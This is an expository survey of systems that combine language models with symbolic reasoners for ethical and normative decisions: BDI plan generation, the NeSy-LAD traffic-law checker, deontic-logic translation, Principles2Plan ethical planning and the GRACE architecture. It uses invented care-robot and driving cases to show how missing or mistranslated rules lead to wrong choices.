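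Normally an AgentSpeak agent fails when it has no plan for a goal. The new agent instead sends a language model a prompt that contains the goal, its current beliefs, and the goals, beliefs and actions it could use. Programmers add a short description of what each of these means, since a name in the code may not make it clear. A parser turns the model's answer into plan-rules, which join the library for later use. The researchers set four conditions for the new plans:

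- No two of them may have both the same trigger and the same context condition.
- They should reuse goals and beliefs that the agent already knows, where these help.
- They may introduce new goals and beliefs.
- They must not use actions that the agent does not know.

The test agent had to find its home on a grid with obstacles, and it started without any plans. A good answer from the model would contain three plan-rules. If the agent is at home, it does nothing. If it sees home in a neighbouring cell, it moves there. Otherwise it picks a random free direction, moves and tries again. Picking a random direction is a new goal, so the agent would call the model again to get a plan for it.

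The researchers ran four models five times each. GPT-4.1 got the agent home in all five runs, Claude 3.7 in three, DeepSeek V3 in two and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. Much stronger models have since appeared, and five runs are too few to rank these four. Using the vocabulary correctly did not guarantee a working plan. Claude and Gemini never misused a goal or belief that the programmers had described, yet the agent failed to get home in six of their ten runs. GPT-4.1 succeeded every time despite misusing a goal once per run on average.

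Ciatto and colleagues checked the plans by running them in the simulation, inspecting them by hand, and asking a language model to compare them with plans written by experts. These checks suit an experiment in which a bad plan leaves a simulated agent wandering around a grid. For an agent in use, the prompt tells the model about the four conditions and the parser must be able to read the answer, but the researchers leave validating plans at run time to future work.

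None of the four conditions concerns ethics. The ban on unknown actions limits which actions an agent can take, but not when it takes them. If a home-care agent can send messages to relatives, a generated plan can make it send one in circumstances that no programmer considered.

A language model that is free to invent beliefs can also write plans that depend on beliefs the rest of the program never updates. For example, a generated plan might share medical information on condition that the patient has "not withdrawn consent". If no other part of the program records a withdrawal, the condition is always true under negation as failure. DeepSeek invented an average of 1.6 beliefs per run, while GPT-4.1 invented none.

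Value-based selection also cannot use generated plans directly. Cranefield and colleagues prepare the solver's problem when they compile the program, so, as they note, the agent's plans cannot change while it runs. A combined agent would have to rebuild the problem after every new plan, and it would need value effects for plans that no programmer has seen. Annotating each action with its value effects would supply these. A generated plan may contain only actions the agent already has, so the solver could add up their effects. But an action's effects can depend on circumstances. For example, telling a daughter about her father's health does more harm to his privacy if he has asked the agent not to tell her.

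### A skipped dose

No published system seems to combine a BDI agent, a language model and ethical plan selection. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) comes close, with a control architecture that uses BDI reasoning, language models and fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, to help social robots recognise, follow and learn social norms. *Values in Social Robots* (Abbo and Belpaeme) proposes a robot that uses language models to respond to people's values, with a design inspired by a theory of how the brain shares information. The parts exist separately, and the following case, including all its numbers, is invented to show how they could work together.

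A home-care agent looks after an elderly man whose daughter is called Anna. At 21:10 he writes: "I've left the evening tablets. They make me dizzy and I'm fine without them. Don't go bothering Anna about it." As in Lilobot, the language model chooses labels from a fixed list, and the program turns each label into a belief. The agent marks each belief with its source, using the annotations that Jason lets programmers attach to beliefs and goals.

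| Evidence | Model's label | Belief | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've left the evening tablets" | Missed dose | He skipped the evening dose | Model |
| Evening compartment of the pillbox still full | None | He skipped the evening dose | Pillbox sensor |
| "They make me dizzy" | Side effect | The tablets make him dizzy | Model |
| "Don't go bothering Anna" | Objection to disclosure | He does not want his daughter told | Model |
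| Contact sheet | None | His daughter is a listed contact | Care record |

A plan's condition can refer to the source marks, so they are useful even before anyone audits the decision. For example, a programmer could allow the agent to contact relatives about a missed dose only if the pillbox sensor confirms it, so that a misread message alone could never trigger a call. However, no sensor can confirm the father's objection, so that belief depends on the language model alone.

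The agent's library has plans for a forgotten dose but none for a dose skipped on purpose, so the agent queries the model, which returns two plans. The relevant values are health, at 70, and privacy, at 90. Both have a target of 100 and a salience of 1.

| Plan | Conditions | Effect on health | Effect on privacy | Total importance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | The pillbox confirms the missed dose, and she is a listed contact | +25 | −40, because he objects | 25 + 2,500 = 2,525 |
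| Remind him at bedtime | He skipped the dose | +5 | 0 | 625 + 100 = 725 |

The conditions of both plans hold. Reminding him leaves the smaller total, so the agent says nothing to the daughter and reminds him at bedtime. Its decision trace reads:

1. 21:10, message received. Labels from the model: missed dose, side effect, objection to disclosure.
2. Five entries added to the beliefs, with sources: three from the model, one from the pillbox and one from the care record.
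3. No plan in the library for a dose skipped on purpose. Plans requested from the model: two received, both with known actions only.
4. Conditions true for both plans.
5. Totals: tell the daughter 2,525, remind him at bedtime 725.
6. Chosen: remind him at bedtime.

The father, his daughter or a nurse could challenge many of these entries. The daughter might argue that a reminder won't help a man who has already decided not to take the tablets, so +5 for health is too high. She could also check how much the outcome depends on the model's third label. If the model had missed the objection, the programmer's milder figure of −10 for privacy would have applied. Telling her would then have left a total of 425, and the agent would have told her against her father's wishes.

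The decision also depends on the past. If the father keeps skipping doses, the value state for health falls and its shortfall carries more weight. With privacy still at 90, the two plans tie when health reaches 25, and below that level the agent tells the daughter despite the objection. Some people would welcome such a threshold, since a father's wish for privacy matters less as the danger grows. But the threshold follows from the targets, the effects and the squared shortfall, and isn't written in the program, so a family would learn of it only if someone did the calculation.

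### The plan that the model left out

The agent could instead have asked the father whether it might call the pharmacist about his dizziness, since a different tablet or time of day might solve the problem. Suppose the agent already has actions for both steps, and that this plan would on average add 20 to health and take 5 from privacy. It would leave a total of 100 + 225 = 325, less than half the total for the reminder. But the model never generated this plan, so the solver never compared it with the others.

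The omission becomes more serious as the father's health declines. With only the two proposed plans, the agent eventually breaks his confidence by telling his daughter. If the pharmacist plan were included, it would beat telling the daughter at every level of health, and the agent would never contact her. The solver finds the best plan only among those it receives, so the model can determine the outcome by omitting a plan, even if every belief and number is correct.

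Rules that check proposals do not solve this problem. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) gives code for a pattern called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", in which rules compare each action a language model proposes with a list of what the task permits. If the action is not on the list, the program refuses it and records the reason "action not granted for this task". An auditor can see every proposal that the rules blocked, but there is no record of an action that the model never proposed.

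Hand-written plan libraries have gaps too. The meal robot could not offer soup because no one had written a plan for it. But that gap is the same on every run, and a reviewer can look for it before anyone uses the robot. A generated set of plans can vary between models and from day to day. In the grid experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote two plans per run on average and DeepSeek wrote five, for the same goal.

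Programmers could reduce the problem by writing a few plans that always enter the comparison, such as asking the person before involving anyone else. They could also have the trace list every available action that no proposed plan used. Here the list would include calling the pharmacy, and a nurse reading it might ask why no plan did so. The nurse would still have to work out what the call could have achieved, so the list is a weak substitute for the missing plan. The trace does contain one clue, because the agent recorded that the tablets make the father dizzy but neither plan does anything about it.

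## Traffic norms and facts found by models and judged by a logical reasoner

The care agent could choose only among plans a model had written. A driver stuck behind an obstacle has fewer options, and the law already contains norms for them. *Enhancing Transparency and Compliance in Automated Decision-Making* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2025) presents NeSy-LAD, a driving system that works with German traffic rules. Language models propose an action, find the rules that apply and look up facts. A program in Prolog, a language for logical deduction, then decides whether the action complies.

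### A broken-down van beside a solid line

In the paper's opening example, an obstacle blocks a car's lane and a solid white line runs along the left of it. Suppose the obstacle is a broken-down van and the oncoming lane is empty. The system then works as follows:

1. A program converts the car's data into facts in an ontology, a formal model of the kinds of things found on roads and the relations between them. The facts include the positions of the car and the van along the road, say 123 and 126, but not that the van is in front.
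2. Two model-based agents discuss the scene. One describes it from the available facts. The other asks for more detail and then proposes one of four actions: overtake, pass within the lane, make a U-turn or wait. Here it proposes overtaking.
3. A search agent compares the proposal and the scene with the stored rules and returns those closest in meaning. These should include the ban on crossing a solid line and the exception for blocked lanes.
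4. Where no known fact settles a condition in these rules, a model writes a database query. One query asks what is in front of the car, and the ontology derives from the two positions that the van is. Another asks for oncoming vehicles and finds none.
5. Prolog starts from the proposed action and works backwards through the rules to see whether the facts support it, giving exceptions priority. The exception holds, so the car may overtake.
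6. Prolog derives the accompanying actions, such as crossing the line and changing lanes. If the obstacle were a motorcycle, another rule would require a gap of 1.5 metres to the side.

If Prolog rejects a proposal, the two agents receive the result and try again, up to a fixed number of times. The search stops at the first action that passes, so when the law allows more than one, the car takes whichever of them the models proposed first. But since there are only four actions, an auditor can easily see which ones the system never tested.

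In Lilobot's recognition step, the model's label became a belief. Here the model writes a query and the ontology returns recorded data, so the model cannot simply invent an oncoming lorry. But the query can be wrong, and Prolog, like many BDI languages, treats anything the agents have not retrieved as false. If the query about oncoming traffic searches the car's own lane by mistake and returns nothing, Prolog concludes that the road is clear. A failed query about the solid line would remove both the exception and the ban.

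### Results on 60 scenarios

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke generated 60 scenarios on a two-lane road, 15 for each of the four actions, varying the traffic, road markings, signs, weather and congestion. The researchers and legal experts had collected rules from legislation and court decisions and formalised 25 of them as prohibitions, obligations and exceptions.

For the baseline, the same language models decided alone. They received a written description of each scenario, the applicable rules in ordinary language, and four worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if both the action and its object or value, such as the speed limit, were right.

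| System | Precision | Recall | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 79.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | 82.1% | 86.3% | 84.2% |
| NeSy-LAD with GPT-3.5 | 85.5% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| NeSy-LAD with GPT-4o | 95.8% | 93.6% | 94.7% |

Adding the symbolic reasoner to GPT-4o raised its score by about ten points. The researchers also point out that NeSy-LAD with the weaker model beat GPT-4o alone, but the lead was 0.75 points and the two scores had standard deviations of about seven and eight points. Both models are now old, and the test does not show how much the reasoner would add to a current one.

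NeSy-LAD did better than the baseline when the right action was to wait, pass or turn round, and worse when it was to overtake. The baseline tended to fall back on overtaking, which helped it when overtaking was right. It also left out rules, misread them or reached conclusions that did not match its own reasoning. Waiting was hard for it because traffic law rarely orders a driver to wait behind an obstacle. The duty to wait follows from the bans on every other action, so a reasoner that applies every ban will find it.

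The remaining errors in NeSy-LAD's overtaking scenarios came mainly from the fourth stage. Some queries had faulty syntax, but more often they were well formed and requested the wrong thing, because the model had misused the rule's context or the ontology's vocabulary. The paper doesn't count these errors or describe what the car did as a result. NeSy-LAD's very high scores on waiting scenarios suggest that it seldom overtook when it should have waited.

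To compare reasoning alone, the researchers left out the third stage, the rule search, and gave both systems the applicable rules. The scores therefore don't measure whether the search agent can find the right rules among 25, let alone in a whole traffic code. They also rest on the assumption that the car's data about the road are correct.

### Which norm applies

In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) had already proposed using a model to find applicable norms. They distinguish norm discovery, which establishes what norms a society has, from norm identification, which establishes which of them apply now. They wanted language models to do both, as well as detect violations and suggest actions that comply.

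In the proposal's example, a child under three asks a childcare robot for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. The robot has some general norms but not every way they might apply, so it queries a language model about whether fetching the scissors would violate any. The model identifies two violations and, when prompted for an alternative, suggests safety scissors with the mother's consent. The robot then stores the new, more specific norms so that it need not ask again, but it would also store a mistaken norm. The proposal has no symbolic reasoner to judge the result. It also lists fitting a model into a BDI agent as an unsolved problem, since something must translate between the model's text and the agent's beliefs and actions.

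The group's first test was a pilot by He, Ranathunga and colleagues, reported in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*. Three models judged whether 80 simulated household stories violated any of ten norms, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the majority view of three people. ChatGPT-4 looked promising, while Mixtral, an open model, performed noticeably worse.

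*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five newer models on five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering and keeping one's place in a queue. The models answered eight questions about each of 30 short stories and 30 comic strips. They averaged 95% on the stories and 84% on the strips. Their lowest scores, with a median of 75%, were on stories in which a bystander is punished for failing to punish someone else.

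These scores are high, but the task is easier than the one a robot would face. Each story was written around a single norm, and the first question, "What is the norm?", implies that there is one. The test does not show whether a model would pick out the relevant norm in a scene with several, or report no norm in a scene with none.

### From a sentence to a formula

Even a correctly identified norm is of no use to Prolog until someone turns it into a formula. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke had a language model help with this and then reviewed the results thoroughly. They print three of the 25 rules, each with a short text beside its formula. The exception for blocked lanes looks like this (an exclamation mark means "not"):

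| Written rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| A vehicle stands still ahead | Vehicle(X), Inoperative(X), InFrontOf(X, J) |
| It blocks the car's lane | block(X, G) |
| A solid white line is on the left | SolidWhiteLine(Y), LeftConnectedTo(G, Y) |
| There is no oncoming traffic | !hasOncomingVehicle(J, W) |
| Nobody can predict when the lane will clear | Missing |
| Crossing is safe | Missing |
| The driver may cross the line to overtake | Overtake(X), Cross(Y), LaneChangeTo(Z) |

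The written rule does not permit crossing the line for a van that will move off in a minute, but the formula does. In the rule for red lights, the text says the driver must not overtake, pass or make a U-turn, but the printed formula lacks the exclamation mark that would negate "Overtake", so overtaking becomes the consequence of a red light. This may be a misprint in the paper rather than an error in the program. Readers can find both problems because the text appears next to the formula, whereas the decision trace alone would show a correct derivation from the wrong rule.

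Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested how well GPT-4.1 makes such translations without human help. They used 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. For each rule, the model had to extract who may or may not do what, describe the scene, including facts the rule does not state, write the Prolog rule and explain it. One of the rules forbids a driver on such a road to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. The model's formula bans only overtaking that uses the oncoming lane, so a car could still overtake a bicycle within its own lane.

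With this four-stage prompt, the model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. With a prompt that gave 19 worked examples instead, it translated 12 correctly, or 11 when the researchers first rewrote the rules in simpler, more regular English. Differences of three or four rules are weak evidence of which prompt is best.

A larger test had a similar error rate. Koumi and Kakas (2026), in *LLM-COGNICA*, had a model translate 550 decision policies into a restricted English that a symbolic reasoner can process. On manual review, 203 (37%) needed correction. The model handled exceptions well but often missed how strong a rule was when the wording only implied it. Of the policies that combined ordinary conditions with a strong rule of this sort, 91% needed correction. Koumi and Kakas also tried an automatic check that scored how closely each translation matched the original's meaning. Translations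 with high scores needed correction about as often as those with low scores, so the check could not replace a human reader.

Some sentences are hard to translate into logic because readers fill in unstated assumptions. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied confidentiality agreements. One clause covers all information, regardless of the form in which a party discloses or records it. A lawyer will conclude that the clause may cover spoken information, but a solver cannot derive this until someone adds that speech is a form of disclosure. When the researchers relabelled an existing dataset by strict logic, they found that 71 conclusions accepted by earlier annotators did not follow. Their own two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion needed an extra assumption.

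In the same study, five language models received the formulas and had to report what the solver would conclude. All five sometimes gave answers that looked formally derived but contradicted the solver. This is a reason to take the verdict directly from the solver, as NeSy-LAD does with Prolog.

### What the choice of logic adds

NeSy-LAD's formulas do not distinguish "may" from "must". The exception for blocked lanes gives a permission and the rule about motorcycles imposes a duty, but both are written as conditions followed by an action. The paper defines compliance as choosing actions that satisfy a rule's consequence whenever its conditions hold. Under a literal reading of this definition, a driver who waits behind the van while the oncoming lane is empty violates the exception. Prolog has no built-in notion of permission, so the researchers handle exceptions with a separate priority mechanism.

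Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a symbol for each. With O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permitted that", the rule could become either of these:

- lane blocked and no oncoming traffic → P(overtake)
- lane blocked and no oncoming traffic → O(overtake)

Under the first formula the driver may wait, and under the second the driver may not.

The logic also determines what follows from a formula. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compares general-purpose first-order logic with three deontic logics. The simplest, KD, uses a set of acceptable worlds. O(stop) means the driver stops in every acceptable world, and P(stop) means the driver stops in at least one. KD always includes at least one acceptable world, so P(stop) follows from O(stop). In first-order logic, "obligatory" and "permitted" are unrelated labels unless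 someone adds a rule connecting them.

Under KD's assumption, O(stop) and O(not stop) contradict each other, because no world can contain both stopping and not stopping. If two rules impose both duties, a KD reasoner must reject the rules as inconsistent, or it can derive any conclusion from them. First-order logic with the two labels would allow both duties without contradiction, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

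Farjami and colleagues tested the logics on 103 short arguments, 47 of them about bioethics and the rest about patterns such as default reasoning and the relations between duties and permissions. Each has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to connect them. A language model translates all three into the chosen logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the model sees the failed step and rewrites the explanation, up to three times. The table gives the number of arguments that ended with a valid explanation, calculated from the paper's percentages. (The percentage for DDLE with DeepSeek appears there as 6019.0, evidently a slip for 60.19.)

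| Logic | What it can express | DeepSeek | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | No built-in duties | 44 | 41 |
| KD | Duties and permissions | 79 | 80 |
| DDLE | Duties that hold under conditions, including after another duty has been broken | 62 | 53 |
| DDL_CJ | The same, and the difference between ideal and actual duties | 63 | 77 |

Changing the logic nearly doubled the number of valid explanations, while changing the model made much less difference except in DDL_CJ. First-order logic was still the best choice for common-sense arguments. The more expressive logics were harder to write, and DeepSeek's syntax error rate was 19.4% in DDL_CJ, compared with 3.9% in first-order logic.

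One of the bioethical arguments concerns a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by fever. It concludes that one ought to give the treatment, from the premises that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. According to the explanation, the refusal would normally count against treatment, but the patient was not competent, so the refusal was not an autonomous decision. Only DDL_CJ produced a valid proof. It could represent each reason as a conditional duty, whereas in the other logics "is a reason for" became a label with no connection to what one ought to do.

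However, the proof needed a new premise from the model, that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. Many people would accept this, but it is a moral premise that decides the case, and the prover confirmed only that the conclusion follows once it is added. A high success rate in this experiment therefore shows that a model can find premises that complete an argument in a given logic. A person still has to judge whether those premises are true.

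Other logics suit rules with exceptions. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) translate an Australian consumer code for telecommunications into a logic in which one rule can override another. They report promising agreement with experts' formulas. GRACE's default logic belongs to the same broad family.

### From traffic law to ethics

A home-care robot could use NeSy-LAD's stages with almost no changes. It would propose sending a picture, find the norm about consent, check whether the resident is undressed, and use Prolog to judge the action.

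The robot would have no legal text, however, because most families have never written down their privacy norms. A reviewer can find the conditions missing from the blocked-lane formula by comparing it with the authoritative rule, and courts settle what unclear rules mean. A search agent can return only what someone has stored, so the robot would need norm discovery before norm identification, and nobody could check the discovered norms against a code.

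Traffic rules also rely mostly on terms that measurement can settle, such as a solid line, a red light or a gap of 1.5 metres. The formula for the blocked-lane exception omits the plainly evaluative condition that crossing must be safe. Programmers could restore it by defining safety in terms of distances and speeds. No comparable measurement can determine whether a refusal is autonomous or a disclosure betrays a confidence, so a model or a person would have to decide whether such terms apply in each case.

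Ethical cases are also harder to score. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke could label each of their 60 scenarios with a correct decision because a fixed set of rules determined it. Farjami and colleagues avoid this problem by making no claim about how their bioethical cases should be decided. They test only whether an explanation supports its verdict.

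## Ethical rules written by a model for a classical planner

NeSy-LAD could start from a traffic code, but Principles2Plan, a prototype from the University of New South Wales, is for robots whose users have only general principles, such as beneficence or privacy. At design time, a language model turns these principles into rules for one planning problem. A planner then searches for the way to reach the goal with the lowest total penalty, which includes penalties for ethical faults.

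### From a principle to a plan

A classical planner works on a simplified world in which every action has a known result. In *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru define a planning task by a starting state, a goal, a set of actions with preconditions and effects, and the variables that describe the world. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard language for writing such tasks. A domain file lists the available actions, and a problem file gives the starting state and goal.

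The planner assembles plans from these actions by itself, so a language model cannot remove an option by failing to propose it. The care agent lost an option that way when it never considered the pharmacist.

Zhong and colleagues lead the user through four pages:

1. On the input page, the user uploads the two PDDL files, describes the starting state and any assumptions, names the principles and picks a language model. Ready-made examples cover autonomous vehicles, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue.
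2. The model writes rules in ordinary language and explains why it wrote each one. Every rule has ethical features, which are good or bad characteristics such as dishonesty. The user adds, deletes or rewrites rules and gives each feature a significance from 1 to 5.
3. The model translates the rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for ethical rules, and the user checks the code against the rules. A program then converts the code into ordinary PDDL in which actions have costs.
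4. Fast Downward, a planner that accepts problems from any field, produces one plan with the ethical rules and another from the original files. The last page shows the two plans side by side.

Both the extension and the conversion come from *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning* (Jedwabny, 2022). The language model is not used after it has written the code.

### The price of a shortcut

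Zhong and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that could take an unauthorised shortcut. If a passenger urgently needs a hospital, beneficence may justify the shortcut, while on a leisure trip the car should avoid the unnecessary risk.

Suppose the road costs 10 and the shortcut costs 6 (invented numbers). Without an ethical rule, the planner always takes the shortcut. The model then writes a rule that gives an unauthorised shortcut on a non-urgent trip the bad feature "needless risk". The user rates this feature 5, and the conversion adds one unit of cost for each level of significance.

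| Trip | Cost of the road | Cost of the shortcut | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Road |
| Urgent | 10 | 6 | Shortcut |

One way to write this in ordinary PDDL is to split the shortcut into two actions. The first requires an urgent trip and has an action cost of 6, and the second requires a non-urgent trip and has an action cost of 11. The starting state determines which one the planner can use.

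Like Prolog, PDDL normally treats unlisted facts as false. If the user forgets to list the emergency, the planner assigns the shortcut an action cost of 11 and sends the patient by road. The user therefore has to recognize the emergency, a step that other designs give to a language model. A deployed car would need another way to determine whether a trip is urgent.

The rating also has no fixed meaning. At level 4 the two routes tie, and at level 3 the shortcut costs 9, so the planner takes it even for a leisure trip. Changing the units can have the same effect. If the domain file doubled its costs, the road would cost 20 and the shortcut 12 + 5 = 17, so even the highest rating would no longer change the route. Zhong and colleagues do not give the formula that turns levels into costs. It could avoid this problem by adjusting the charges to the costs in the domain file, but a user who sees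 only a scale from 1 to 5 cannot tell whether it does.

The result also depends on the planner's settings. Fast Downward guarantees a lowest-cost plan only under some settings, while others let it return a reasonably good plan sooner. Because the routes differ by only one unit, the planner could return the shortcut on a leisure trip under a faster setting, even if every rule and cost was correct.

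Good features need different treatment, because planners of this kind do not accept negative costs. With negative costs, a robot could keep lowering a plan's total cost by repeating a rewarded action. A conversion can instead add a cost to every plan that lacks the good feature. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) proposed an earlier form of these ethical rules and converted them into soft goals, which a plan may miss for a penalty.

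### Adding costs or ranking values

Because the planner adds up penalties, many small faults can outweigh a serious one. For example, suppose a care robot has to bring a forgetful man to dinner. It can tell him falsely that his son has arrived, or it can remind him six times. If the penalty is 5 for dishonesty and 1 for nagging with each reminder, the robot lies, because the reminders add up to 6.

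*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by placing values in strict levels of priority. The method compares two plans on the highest level and considers a lower level only if the plans are equal on every level above it. If honesty ranks above avoiding nagging, the robot reminds the man, even if that takes sixty reminders.

Grandi and colleagues show why priority levels are needed with the example of a robot that cannot satisfy both "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". If both values have the same priority, giving up either one counts as an equally small sacrifice. The robot's own goals also get a level, and they recommend capping that level so that a goal such as finishing a delivery cannot override safety.

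Strict levels rule out trade-offs, as in the shortcut example. If avoiding needless risk ranks above saving time, a car on a leisure trip must take the road even if it is a hundred times longer and the risk on the shortcut is tiny. Costs allow a trade-off between risk and time, but someone has to choose numbers that give the right answer in cases nobody has yet considered.

Penalties can imitate strict levels if the penalty for one fault exceeds the largest possible total for faults at lower levels. For the forgetful man, a penalty of 61 for lying would be enough if the robot could never give more than sixty reminders. A scale that adds between 1 and 5 units cannot do this.

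Giving an action a cost also doesn't forbid it. If lying were the only way to bring the man to dinner, the planner would choose it however high its finite cost, because a plan has to reach the goal. To rule out lying, a programmer would have to change the action's preconditions, and the planner might then report that no plan exists. For a serious wrong this is the better result, because a person can then decide what to do.

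Another difficulty is that whether an action is wrong can depend on what comes later. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, point out that machine ethics traditionally judged actions one at a time, and they extend such judgments to whole plans. A robot that takes a resident's keys to open the medicine cabinet does nothing wrong if it brings them back, but a penalty for taking the keys would apply whether or not the robot returned them. PDDL can instead penalize any plan that ends with the keys missing, but the model or the user has to think of writing the rule that way.

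According to Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, most work on ethical planning translates ethical constraints into utilities or preferences. They suggest that ethical planning differs from other planning with preferences mainly in its critical need for explanation. Principles2Plan keeps much of the material needed for an explanation. A passenger who asks why the car took the longer road could see the rule, the feature, the rating of 5 and the comparison of 11 with 10, and could object to any of them.

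### The original evaluation

Zhong and colleagues report that, with the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the generated rules had a Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82 to reference rules, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases. They call these results "not exceptional" but promising.

They cite the figures to *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025), a survey of the field that Zhong, Song and colleagues submitted in July 2024, about six months before DeepSeek released R1. The citation is probably a mistake. The same two figures appear in the abstract of *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026), a study by Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, which the research group publishes on its *Machine Ethics* page.

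According to the abstract, the researchers used nine planning scenarios from three domains, and code generation succeeded "with minimal manual edits", so some of the successes may include small corrections by a person. The percentage equals 37 out of 45, which would fit five attempts at each scenario, although other totals would give the same figure. Nine scenarios are too few to show how the method would perform across the situations a care robot encounters.

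Code can also run but express the rule incorrectly. Suppose the model drops the condition "non-urgent" when it translates the rule about shortcuts. The planner accepts the code and produces the right route for a leisure trip. On an urgent trip, however, it gives the shortcut a weight of 11 and so takes the patient by the slower road. Checking only that the planner returned a plan would not reveal this mistake.

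Even ordinary PDDL was hard for many models at the time. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some could write actions to complete a planning domain. PDDL-Ethical is probably harder, because training data will contain far fewer examples of it. Newer models may write both more reliably.

Better models would not remove the problem with the similarity score. Sentence-BERT turns a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and places sentences with related meanings close together. Researchers usually compare two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

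similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how closely two texts are related, which is useful for finding passages on the same subject. Consider these two rules:

- Do not take an unauthorised shortcut unless the passenger needs urgent care.
- Do not take an unauthorised shortcut even if the passenger needs urgent care.

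They share their subject and almost all their words, so a measure of this kind is likely to rate them as very similar, even though they lead to opposite routes in an emergency. The similarity check that Koumi and Kakas tried on translated policies was also unreliable.

A perfect similarity score would show only that the model agreed with whoever wrote the reference rules. If those rules overlooked the resident's privacy, a generated rule that protected it could lower the score. To test whether the rules are ethically sound, researchers would need people to judge them directly, preferably without knowing which ones a model wrote. They could also ask people which plan is acceptable in each scenario and count how often the planner chooses it.

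### What a reviewer can catch

Zhong and colleagues expect the model to write some inconsistent or imperfect rules, and they rely on the user to correct them. A user who reads that the car must avoid the shortcut even in an emergency can delete the rule or add an exception. The code page also displays the rules, so the user can compare them with the code and notice if a condition has disappeared. The model's explanations help the user see what a rule is for, though a persuasive explanation may make a weak rule look better than it is.

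Few people have both the technical knowledge and the knowledge of the field that this review requires. Zhong and colleagues want experts in ethically sensitive fields to use the system, but they assume that users understand the basics of planning and are familiar with PDDL and PDDL-Ethical. They acknowledge that such experts are unlikely to have this technical knowledge, and leave the problem for future work. A nurse, for example, can judge whether a late tablet matters more than a resident's privacy but may not notice a missing "not" in the code.

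The final page lets a nurse compare two lists of actions without reading PDDL, but each comparison covers only one starting state. If the problem file describes an urgent trip, the two plans are the same whether the rule about shortcuts is correct, badly translated or missing from the code, as long as the mistake does not affect urgent trips. The user has to change the facts and run the planner again to see the rule's effect.

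A missing rule is harder to notice than a bad one. Suppose a care robot must fetch a resident's tablets from the bathroom while she is in the bath. The planner assigns a cost of 4 to going in at once and 9 to waiting. The user names only beneficence as a principle, and the model writes a single rule, that delaying medicine is harmful. The user rates the delay 3, which raises the cost of waiting to 12. The planner sends the robot in, since no rule adds a cost for violating the resident's privacy.

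The rule is reasonable and its code is correct, so someone who checks both will find no error. The only sign of trouble is that the robot walks in on a woman in her bath, and a reviewer who is thinking about medicine may miss this in a line such as "enter bathroom". A missing rule is harder to catch than a bad one because the reviewer has no sentence to disagree with and must think of the rule independently, which is much of the work the system is supposed to save.

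Adding a privacy rule may still not protect her. Suppose the reviewer adds a rule against entering while someone is bathing and rates it 5. At one unit of cost per level, entering then costs 4 + 5 = 9, while waiting still costs 12. Lowering the delay to level 1 only reduces the cost of waiting to 10. No combination of ratings makes the robot wait, so the reviewer would need to forbid the action or change the scale. A reviewer who read the list of rules without rechecking the plan would wrongly believe that the robot respected her privacy.

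The domain file also limits the rules. If it contains no fact about whether someone is bathing, the code cannot express the privacy rule until someone adds that fact and specifies which actions change it. Whoever wrote the file may have left the fact out because it had nothing to do with fetching tablets, but a language model might suggest adding it.

Reviewers could look for missing rules more systematically by writing down what each principle requires before they read the model's list. They could also have several models write rules for the same problem and examine every rule that only some of them wrote, although this would not reveal a rule that all the models missed. Zhong and colleagues plan to add dialogue and suggestions to the system. They report no trial with users, so it is unknown how many bad or missing rules reviewers would notice. They also concede that the current prototype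 may require more human intervention, although the system is meant to reduce the labour of writing rules by hand.

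## GRACE, a moral module around a language-model therapist

Principles2Plan relies on a user to notice missing rules before the planner runs. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), an architecture from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, can also gain rules later. An advisor watches the agent and, when it acts wrongly, supplies the reason it should have acted on. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) illustrate the design with TherapAI, an imaginary language-model assistant that offers mental health support, but they do not endorse hasty use of AI in psychotherapy.

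In GRACE, the language model can be the acting agent, with a symbolic reasoner limiting what it may do, whereas in the planning and traffic systems it prepared material for the symbolic reasoner.

### The flattening problem

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* describes an ordinary agent with two equations:

b_t = u(b_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = π(b_t)

At each step t, the agent updates its internal state b with a new observation o. A policy π then maps the updated state to an action a. For a chat assistant, the state includes the conversation so far, and the policy is the network that generates the next reply.

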